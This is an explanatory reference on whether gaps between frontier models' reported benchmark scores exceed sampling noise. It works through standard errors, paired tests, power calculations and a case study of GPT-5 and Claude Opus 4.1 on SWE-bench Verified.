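# Whether gaps between frontier models' reported benchmark scores exceed sampling noise

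## What a reported benchmark score is and where its noise comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare their models with earlier ones and with those of rivals. A developer usually releases a model with a system card, a document that reports the results of capability and safety tests. The card normally includes a table with one benchmark per row and one model per column, and the new model often leads its rivals by only a few percentage points. Each score comes from a limited number of tasks, so it depends partly on chance. Developers seldom estimate how much for these tables, although the methods for doing so are old and fairly simple.

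In June 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5. Its capability table shows that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work in a command-line environment, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. To decide whether the 4.6-point gap reflects a real difference in ability, a reader would need to know how many tasks there were, how many attempts each model had, whether both worked under the same conditions and, ideally, which tasks each passed.

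A task is one scored item of a benchmark, such as a question or a software bug to fix, and a trial is one attempt by a model at one task. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Many developers therefore run several trials per task and average the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and time limits. Developers also choose an effort level, which sets how much computation the model uses for reasoning.

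Anthropic reports that its own score in the row comes from 89 tasks with five trials each, 445 trials in all, run at high effort on a harness called mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5's 83.4% comes from a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials. Rival models' scores throughout the table come from their developers' system cards or from public leaderboards. The table has no error bars or per-task results, although a chart of welfare measures a few pages earlier in the same card shows 95% confidence intervals.

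Gaps of this kind are common. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other universities, says that evaluators routinely discard per-task results once they have the overall score. The number of tasks behind a score can also differ from the benchmark's nominal size. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems.

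### Standard error and significance

Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and model A gets 50 right while model B gets 52. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this case to show that scores are noisy even when the models' answers involve no randomness, because another 100 questions of the same kind would have produced different totals. If A has an even chance of knowing the answer to a new question, its total will typically land about 5 away from 50 (the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5). That typical distance, 5 percentage points, is the standard error of the score, and B's 2-point lead is well below it.

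The following calculations are this reference's own. The gap between two scores has a larger standard error than either score because both scores vary. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For B's lead the interval is 2 ± 13.9, so B could be anywhere from 12 points worse than A to 16 points better. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level when two equally good models would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5% of repetitions. In practice, this means the interval excludes zero, which would require B to lead by about 14 points. On a test of 10,000 questions, every standard error would be a tenth as large, and the same 2-point lead would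 be significant.

A lead that fails this test may still be real, because 100 questions are too few to show a 2-point difference in either direction.

An error bar on a chart can show either a standard error or a confidence interval. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that a bar of one standard error each way has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, though people tend to read it as nearly certain to do so. The bar must be roughly doubled in length to show a 95% interval.

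### The draw of tasks and the draw of trials

In the true-or-false example, all the noise came from the draw of tasks. The scores would have differed if the test's makers had picked other, equally good questions. Real models add a second source of noise, the draw of trials, because rerunning a model on the same tasks gives a different score. Wang calls the first kind data noise and the second prediction noise.

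Anyone with enough computing resources can measure the second source by running the test again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two settings of temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its words). They repeated each combination ten times. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, did not remove the spread, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still vary. None of these combinations averaged above 64%, and a model that passes 95% of its tasks has less room to vary, so the range does not necessarily apply to today's leading models. The range describes single runs, and Bjarnason and colleagues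 find that papers too rarely report how many runs a score is based on.

Averaging over repeated trials reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, Miller (2024) works through an example in which the model's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running four cuts it by half. More trials can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks and can only be reduced by adding more tasks.

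When a score averages several trials, the sampling of tasks may well add more noise than the variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports scores of 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra on a new coding benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each. It found that rerunning the models barely changed the scores, and that most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the benchmark.

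Wang appears to find the opposite, reporting that across many benchmarks, random variation between trials usually contributes more noise than the selection of tasks. But Wang uses a paired comparison, which measures the gap between two models task by task rather than the score of one model. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so an unlucky selection of tasks lowers both scores and much of the effect cancels in the gap. Random failures on individual trials do not cancel. Readers who have only the two overall scores from a launch table cannot measure how much cancels, which is one reason the missing per-task results matter.

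### These tasks, or tasks like them

The sampling of tasks counts as noise only if the reader wants to know whether Mythos 5 would also beat GPT-5.5 on further tasks of the same kind. In that case, noise comes from both the tasks and the trials, and even a thousand trials per task would not make up for having only 89 tasks. For a comparison on exactly these 89 tasks, only the trials are random, and the standard error shrinks towards zero as trials are added.

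In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval. In its analysis of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a lead is "significant" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of accuracy is meant.

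Wang argues that the narrower question is the right one only in special cases, such as a driving test with a published list of questions, or a famous open problem that matters for its own sake. Wang therefore calls Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals incorrect, because they account for the sampling of trials but not of tasks. That seems a little harsh, since the intervals are sound for the narrower question. But most people who consult a Terminal-Bench score want to know how a model will do on their own tasks, not just on the 89 in the benchmark.

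The standard error for the wider question assumes that tasks were drawn at random from a larger population, but benchmark makers usually write tasks by hand, take them from exams or pick what is convenient. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used any random sampling of items, and 7.0% used nothing else. Miller describes the larger population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", so a critic can fairly ask what an interval for it means.

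The reply is that anyone who generalises from a benchmark already treats its tasks as stand-ins for others. Bean and colleagues themselves regard the items as effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set. The standard error then helps show whether a conclusion would hold on a new test with the same distribution of difficulty, as Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains. Careless selection adds further error, for instance when a benchmark favours tasks that are easy to grade. So the objection doesn't rescue a lead that fails the significance test, and it leaves some doubt about one that passes. The reply is weaker when a benchmark's makers deliberately balance easy and hard tasks, because this reduces the chance variation between possible sets of tasks, and the simple formula then somewhat overstates the noise.

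### Bias

Noise moves a score up or down at random and shrinks with more data. Bias, which shifts the score in the same direction every time, would remain even in a benchmark of a million tasks, and a confidence interval does not measure it.

The best-known case is contamination, in which test questions, or discussions of them, end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that scores on public benchmarks partly reflect memorised questions and answers. If one developer filtered its training data better than another, this distorts the gap between their models by an amount the standard error does not measure. Wrong answer keys also distort scores, because they mark a correct answer as wrong on every rerun and can penalise the better model more often than the weaker one. Per-task results make such items much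 easier to find.

Harnesses, the software around the models, can matter more than either. According to Epoch AI, changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's own card attributes smaller changes in a Mythos score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, to a bug fix in one tool and a higher limit on the length of each turn. It also says that Terminus-2, the harness Anthropic previously used for Terminal-Bench, had 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent at one effort level. Since Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 used different harnesses, some of the 4.6-point gap between them may come from the harnesses.

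Picking out the highest score can turn noise into bias. The model at the top of a table is there partly through ability and partly through luck, so its score tends to be a little too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect on several public leaderboards. Its corrections are often well under a point, but the rankings are less certain than that suggests. On one leaderboard, each of the top two entries could plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth.

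### How often anyone tests a lead

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read 445 benchmark papers and found that 16.0% of them, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". The most quoted figure on this subject, that 16% of benchmark papers run any statistical test, is a shortened version of that finding. Bean and colleagues use the shorter version in their recommendations, where they refer to papers that "conducted any statistical testing", and Arawjo repeats it. A paper that printed a standard deviation beside its scores could count toward the 16% without having tested any gap, so the share with a proper significance test may be lower.

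The figure also covers only academic papers, from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, and it did not include system cards. Many gaps are large enough to pass any reasonable test, so the figure does not mean that the other 84% reported only chance differences, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions.

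Small gaps between reported scores often do not exceed sampling noise. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) compared all 45 pairs of the ten highest entries on a public leaderboard. In 39 pairs there was too little data to tell which entry was better, and only 5 comparisons were stable. The threshold was a practical margin of 2 points, so a less strict rule might settle a few more.

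There is no comparable count for the developers' own tables. Miller wrote in 2024 that industry practice was to print the best result in bold without necessarily testing it for statistical significance, and named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a recent exception. By 2026 Arawjo was seeing more error bars from AI companies, but almost all showed standard errors, often without a clear label. The only report Arawjo had found whose error bars showed 95% intervals was from METR, an independent evaluation group. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to the June models, gives standard errors for at least one row, a test of scientific work, where they range from 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

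## How to rebuild the standard error of a gap from published figures

When a developer publishes two scores without error bars, readers can usually still work out much of the sampling noise from the published figures. The score, the number of tasks and the number of trials per task limit each score's standard error to a known range. The standard error of the gap also depends on how often the two models pass and fail the same tasks, which only per-task results show. The cases in later sections all use the procedure below. Most of its formulas are textbook statistics that Miller adapted to language models, and calculations not attributed to anyone are this reference's own.

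### One score, one trial per task

Suppose a model attempts n tasks once each and passes a share p of them. If each result is like an independent coin toss that comes up "pass" with probability p, the score has the binomial standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The product p(1 − p), where p is the score, is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a score of 95% on the same tasks has a standard error of 1.0 point.

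Treating each task as a coin toss works even when some tasks are much harder than others, provided the tasks count as a random draw from a larger pool. The model's chance of passing a randomly drawn task is p whatever the mix of difficulty. Where a benchmark gives partial credit, the binomial formula gives an upper bound, and the real standard error is usually smaller. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the formula for partial-credit scores too, which tends to make the intervals for those scores too wide.

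### Several trials per task

With K trials per task, the two sources of noise have to be kept apart. Let T be the variance between tasks, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one task to the next. Let W be the variance within tasks, meaning how much single attempts at the same task vary on average. The standard error of the averaged score is then:

SE = √( (T + W/K) / n )

A launch table gives neither T nor W, but for pass-or-fail tasks they add up to p(1 − p), which the reader knows, so the standard error must fall within a range. It is smallest when the model has the same chance of passing every task. T is then zero, and the standard error is √( p(1 − p) / (nK) ), as if there were nK separate tasks. It is largest when the model always passes or always fails a given task. Repeated trials then add no information, and the standard error is √( p(1 − p) / n ). For a score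 of 80% on 500 tasks with five trials each, the standard error is between 0.8 and 1.8 points.

The lower limit is unrealistic because it requires all tasks to be equally hard. Wang finds that a model's chances of success across tasks tend to follow a U-shaped curve, with most tasks near 0% or 100%. This curve, a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, splits the variance evenly between T and W. In the example, that gives a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.6 / 500), or 1.4 points.

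The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough check, since the variance between whole runs on the same n tasks is W/n. The open coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% on one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The binomial standard error is 2.1 points, so W made up about (1.0/2.1)², or a quarter, of the total variance. On the other harness, the model averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so W's share was about half. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the two shares may not really differ. If W is a quarter of the total, the standard error in the example is 1.6 points. The upper limit of 1.8 is therefore a fairly good and cautious substitute when nothing else is known.

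All this concerns how the models would do on further tasks of the same kind. For a comparison on exactly these tasks, T drops out and the standard error is √( W / (nK) ), which cannot exceed √( p(1 − p) / (nK) ). That upper limit is also the lower limit on the standard error for further tasks. Using all nK trials in the binomial formula to draw conclusions about new tasks is a mistake because, as Miller warns, several answers to one question are not independent draws.

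### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks can be related to each other as well. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a coding benchmark may take many tasks from one code repository. If a model copes badly with that passage or repository, it loses several tasks at once. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + S / n² )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error. S is a sum over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group, and each pair contributes the product of the two tasks' deviations from the model's mean score. The product is positive when the model passes both tasks or fails both, and negative when it passes only one. If the products sum to zero, the ordinary standard error is correct. If the model either passes every task in a group or fails every one, each group counts as a single task.

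Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same school mathematics questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

Computing S requires per-task results. Without them, a reader can use the design effect, a shortcut from survey statistics. If each group has m tasks and the results of any two tasks in the same group have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r and the standard error by the square root of that factor. The formula for several trials is a special case in which the K trials of one task form a group of size K and r equals T/(T + W).

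The value of r has to come from earlier results. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked how well such borrowed values predict the noise in real evaluations. One check used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions made by changing the names and numbers in templates. For a small open model, r within templates was 0.74. A test of 100 questions, ten from each of ten templates, then has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and a standard error 2.8 times the ordinary one. Qiu predicted a standard error of 9.4 points, and repeated draws of such tests gave 9.2.

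Sharing a repository correlates results much less than sharing a template does, but even a small correlation adds up in large groups. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories, and Qiu found a median r of 0.034 across 129 publicly submitted systems. If each repository contributed about 42 tasks, the design effect would be 2.4, and the standard error of an 80% score would rise from 1.8 to 2.8 points. The real repositories are very unequal in size, which raises the standard error somewhat further. This larger standard error is appropriate for generalizing to code outside those 12 repositories, but it is too large for generalizing to further tasks from the same 12.

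Grouping tasks by repository probably affects a gap less than it affects a single score. When Qiu removed differences in task difficulty, the median r fell to 0.012. Much of the effect therefore comes from some repositories having harder tasks, which largely affects both models alike.

Even full per-task results don't help much when there are very few groups. Qiu also built 95% intervals by resampling whole groups, a method closely related to Miller's formula. These intervals contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository. Ordinary intervals widened with a borrowed r contained the right value 93% to 98% of the time on these concentrated tests. The borrowed r is still approximate for any particular model, since r ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across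 the middle 90% of systems.

### The gap between two scores

Call the standard errors of the two scores SE(A) and SE(B). The deviation of the gap from its true value is A's deviation minus B's. Squaring it gives A's squared deviation, plus B's, minus twice their product. Averaged over many repetitions, this becomes:

SE(gap)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same task. If the models took different tasks, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to the unpaired one, √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ). If they took the same tasks, ρ is usually positive, and a paired comparison gains from the smaller standard error.

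Anyone with per-task results can calculate the variance of the gap without ρ. Let b be the number of tasks that only A passes and c the number that only B passes. The variance is then ( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / n, a formula that Wang also gives. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses the same two counts and checks whether the split between b and c is more uneven than b + c tosses of a fair coin would plausibly produce.

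Suppose that model A scores 80% and model B 76% on the same 500 tasks, with one trial each, and that nobody has published the per-task results. The standard errors of the scores are 1.79 and 1.91 points. An unpaired comparison, which treats the two scores as independent, gives the gap a standard error of √(1.79² + 1.91²), or 2.6 points, so the 4-point lead is 1.53 standard errors. The p-value, which is the probability that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, is about 0.13. By this calculation, A's lead is not significant.

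With a correlation of 0.5, however, the standard error is 1.85 points and the p-value is about 0.03. The verdict depends on a number that is missing from the table, but the reader can work out how large that number would have to be. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 standard errors and solving for ρ gives the threshold:

ρ* = ( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − (gap/1.96)² ) / ( 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) )

In the example ρ* is 0.39. The correlation can also be translated into a count of the tasks on which exactly one model succeeds.

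| Correlation | Tasks only one model passes | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 172 | 2.6 points | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 129 | 2.3 points | 0.08 |
| 0.39 | 105 | 2.0 points | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 87 | 1.85 points | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 1.3 points | 0.002 |

A passed 400 tasks and B passed 380, so b exceeds c by 20 in every row. The rows differ in how many tasks only one of the models passed. The 20-task gap is hard to attribute to chance when the split is 53 to 33, but chance could plausibly explain it when the split is 96 to 76.

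If ρ* is zero or below, the lead is significant even in the unpaired test, and per-task results are unlikely to change that, since negative correlations between models are unlikely. Other leads are too small for any per-task results to make them significant. Two models with different scores can't have perfectly correlated results, and the maximum correlation in the example is 0.89, reached if B passes only tasks that A also passes. With one trial per task, a lead of five tasks or fewer can't be significant in McNemar's exact test, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for a split of 6 to 0.

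### How similar two models' results are

Whether 0.39 is a high threshold depends on how strongly models' results correlate in practice. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, with one trial per task, the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one score. For two models with similar scores, this means a correlation of about 0.5. The U-shaped curve also predicts this if the same tasks are hard for both models. Wang notes exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which models score little better than chance, where the results are closer to independent.

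*Legal Research Bench* (2026) gave 13 recent frontier models the same 413 legal research questions and published the counts b and c for each pair of neighbours on its leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. Together with their scores of 42.9% and 40.0%, these counts imply a correlation of 0.55. Across the 12 pairs, the implied correlations range from 0.35 to 0.56, with a median of 0.45. The threshold of 0.39 is towards the lower end of that range, so A's 4-point lead in the example would probably be significant.

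Pairing often doesn't change whether a gap is significant. In *Legal Research Bench*, only two of the 12 gaps are significant in the paired test, and the same two are significant in an unpaired calculation from the overall scores. Pairing does lower their p-values a lot, from about 0.03 to 0.001 in one case and from just under 0.05 to 0.006 in the other. For two similar scores with a correlation of 0.5, pairing changes the verdict only for gaps between about 1.4 and 2 unpaired standard errors.

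The band is wider when each score averages several trials. Averaging removes some of the random failures, which the models don't share, but keeps the differences in task difficulty, which they do share, so the correlation between their averaged results rises. Wang calculates the effect for models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 tasks. In an unpaired comparison with one trial each, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4.

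*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, with 100 tasks and five runs per model, shows the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with a paired 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7, about 11 points wide. A reader with only the two scores and the number of tasks would have to allow for an unpaired interval up to 26 points wide. The lead isn't significant even with the paired interval, which includes zero.

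Evaluators who have per-task results can now do most of these calculations with free software. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of results by task and model and returns confidence intervals, McNemar's test and other paired tests, intervals for grouped tasks, and power calculations. The library directly reads the output of two common evaluation tools.

Chandrahas also applies the library to a published table without per-task results, the Llama 3 report's scores for nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Chandrahas builds a list of passes and fails that matches each model's reported score, then runs unpaired tests. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models with adjacent scores are not significant. One of them is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Its unpaired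 standard error is 0.37 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction, so the lead would be significant without it. Chandrahas treats three as an upper limit because a paired test would be more powerful if the models' results are positively correlated.

### Small samples and scores near 0% or 100%

The intervals so far rely on the normal approximation, which assumes that a score's possible values form a bell curve around the true value. This approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works well for thousands of tasks, but many tests of frontier models have a hundred or fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it for small benchmarks.

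A simulation tested how well the normal approximation works on small benchmarks. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 tasks, the normal approximation's intervals did so 92.5% of the time. They did so less often with fewer tasks. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results, also did worse.

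The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 tasks is an average over all accuracies. The approximation is weakest near 0% and 100%, and leading models often score near 100%. For a true accuracy of 95% and 100 tasks, the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 88% of the time. The method fails at a perfect score, where the formula gives a standard error of zero even though a model that passed 20 tasks out of 20 could still fail another.

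Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one replacement for a single score. With z = 1.96 for 95%, its centre and half-width are:

centre = ( p + z²/(2n) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )

The 95% Wilson interval is centred a little closer to 50% than the score is, and it stays between 0% and 100%. For 95 passes out of 100, it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, while the normal approximation runs from 90.7% to 99.3%. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

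For a gap between two small samples, the traditional choice is Fisher's exact test. It holds the total number of passes fixed and calculates how often randomly dividing the results between the two models would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Suppose one model passes all 20 tasks and another passes 16. If the 40 results are divided at random, the chance that all four failures fall to one particular model is 4,845 in 91,390, or 5.3%. The two-sided p-value is 0.11. The normal approximation gives 0.025, so this 20-point gap is significant at the 5% level under the approximation but not under the exact test.

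Bowyer and colleagues find that Fisher's test, by contrast, is too conservative, especially in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. In the example, that calculation gives a 97.6% probability that the first model is better, and the 95% interval for the gap just excludes zero. When reasonable methods disagree about the same 40 results, as they do here, it is fairest to call the case borderline.

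A paired test is still inconclusive here. If both models took the same 20 tasks and one passed them all, the published scores are enough to show that the models differ on four tasks, all in the same direction. The exact version of McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.125.

There is no agreed minimum number of tasks for using the normal approximation safely. Wang accepts it above about 100 tasks, while Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cut-off because it depends on the accuracy and the structure of the data.

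### How many tasks a gap needs

Power is the probability that a test will find a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For that level and a 5% significance threshold, Miller's formula for the number of tasks comes to:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where δ is the true gap and V is the variance of the per-task difference between the two models. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. Because δ is squared, detecting half the gap takes four times as many tasks.

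In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses 1/9 for V, but the correct value is 1/12. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, and the covariance between them is 1/24, so V is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. This lowers the requirement to 727 questions. The advice still holds, though, because the example assumes that the models' answers involve no randomness, and ordinary single trials require more questions.

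For two models that score around 80% with one trial per task, V is about 0.32 without pairing and 0.16 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives these approximate numbers of tasks:

| True gap | Tasks needed, unpaired | Tasks needed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,100 | 12,600 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,100 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 points | 250 | 130 |

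With 500 tasks, someone who has the per-task results can reliably detect a 5-point gap, while a reader who has only the launch table needs a gap of about 7 points. If A's true lead over B in the earlier example were exactly 4 points, a new set of 500 tasks would show a significant lead about 58% of the time if the models' results were paired by task, and about 33% of the time if they were not.

Running more trials per question also lowers the smallest detectable gap. For a benchmark of 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one trial to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected variance, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

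Published power calculations don't always include the noise from the choice of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. The formula gives matching numbers when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points and there is no other noise. Nine runs would therefore be enough to establish a 2-point gain on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not necessarily on new ones.

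## GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, scored on 477 or 500 tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and reported a score of 74.5% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, reported a score of 74.9%, and called the model state of the art. But OpenAI had left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, enough to change which model is ahead.

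SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It has no access to the tests that grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest check that the change hasn't broken existing behavior. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

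OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench, in which some tests rejected correct fixes and some task descriptions were too vague. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

### The 23 omitted tasks

OpenAI omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", according to its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which lists them in a footnote. They don't look like a random sample, since seven come from the plotting library matplotlib. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports the 74.5% score on all 500 tasks and notes that OpenAI's scores use 477.

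Omissions like this are fairly common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, uses 484 tasks and notes that Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it got all 500 working. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, more strictly count every failure against the model, including failures of the test infrastructure, because a smaller denominator can inflate scores. Either rule is reasonable if it applies to both models, but here each developer used its own.

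GPT-5's reported 74.9% of 477 tasks is about 357.3 passes. Its score on the full benchmark would be 71.5% (357.3/500) if all 23 omitted tasks were counted as failures, and 76.1% (380.3/500) if they were all counted as passes. The standard errors in the table use the unpaired formula with one trial per task, which is the cautious choice when the number of trials is unknown.

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5's lead | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
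|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 74.9% | 74.5% | +0.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.89 |
| Counted as failures | 71.5% | 74.5% | −3.0 points | 2.8 points | 0.28 |
| Counted as passes | 76.1% | 74.5% | +1.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.57 |

The published scores have standard errors of 1.99 points for GPT-5 and 1.95 for Opus 4.1, so the gap between them has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from −5.1 to +5.9. Which model leads depends on how the 23 tasks are treated, and none of the three gaps is significant. If both developers averaged four trials per task and the variance splits evenly between tasks and trials, as in Wang's U-shaped curve, the gap's standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and even the 3.0-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors.

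OpenAI had done the same calculation for an earlier model, GPT-4.1. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which omits the same 23 tasks, says that the model's score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if those tasks count as zero. The method used here gives the same result (0.546 × 477/500 = 52.1%). The GPT-5 post does not include an adjusted score. If the omitted tasks counted as zero, GPT-5 would have been three points behind Claude Opus 4.1, which was released two days earlier.

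GPT-5 would probably pass some of the 23 omitted tasks but not all of them. Its full-benchmark scores in those two extreme cases differ by 23/500, or 4.6 points. To tie with Opus 4.1 on the full benchmark, GPT-5 would have to pass a little over 15 of the 23 tasks, or 66%. At its pass rate on the other 477, it would pass about 17 and keep its 0.4-point lead. Which model scores higher therefore depends on whether the omitted tasks are somewhat harder for GPT-5 than the rest.

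Epoch AI has examined how its own 16 omitted tasks affect scores. They could move a score by up to 3.2 points, but at least one run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of them, and leaving them out changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 point. OpenAI's 23 omitted tasks may well have a similarly small effect, but even a small effect can reverse a lead of 0.4 points.

### Checking a denominator with the GRIM test

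GPT-5's reported 74.9% cannot come from a single run on 477 tasks, because 357 passes give 74.8% and 358 give 75.1%. The score must be an average of several runs or be based on a different number of tasks. A single run on 478 tasks, for example, could produce it.

This check comes from psychology, where it is called GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) used it on averages of whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 7. Such ratings add up to a whole number, so many averages are impossible when there are few participants. Of the 71 journal articles they could check, 36 contained at least one average that didn't fit the stated sample size. Brown and Heathers obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

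A reported score of 74.9% could have been anything from 74.85% up to 74.95% before rounding, which on 477 tasks means between 357.03 and 357.51 passes. That range contains no whole number, so a single run on 477 tasks can't have produced the score. With n results, the range is n/1000 passes wide, so a single run on 477 tasks can produce just under half of all percentages with one decimal. From about 1,000 results upwards, every such percentage is possible and this check can't rule any out. If scores were reported to two decimals, the check would work up to about 10,000 results.

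Repeated trials multiply the number of results, which quickly makes a rounded score less useful for working out how it was produced. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes runs with four tries at each of the 477 tasks, or 1,908 results, so either 1,429 or 1,430 passes would give 74.9%. But according to the card, the 74.9% came from a separate run with a different verbosity setting, so the number of tries per task is uncertain, and two or three would also fit. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% can't come from one run on 500 tasks either, since 372 passes give 74.4% and 373 give 74.6%. Anthropic probably averaged several runs too, but didn't give the number in its announcement.

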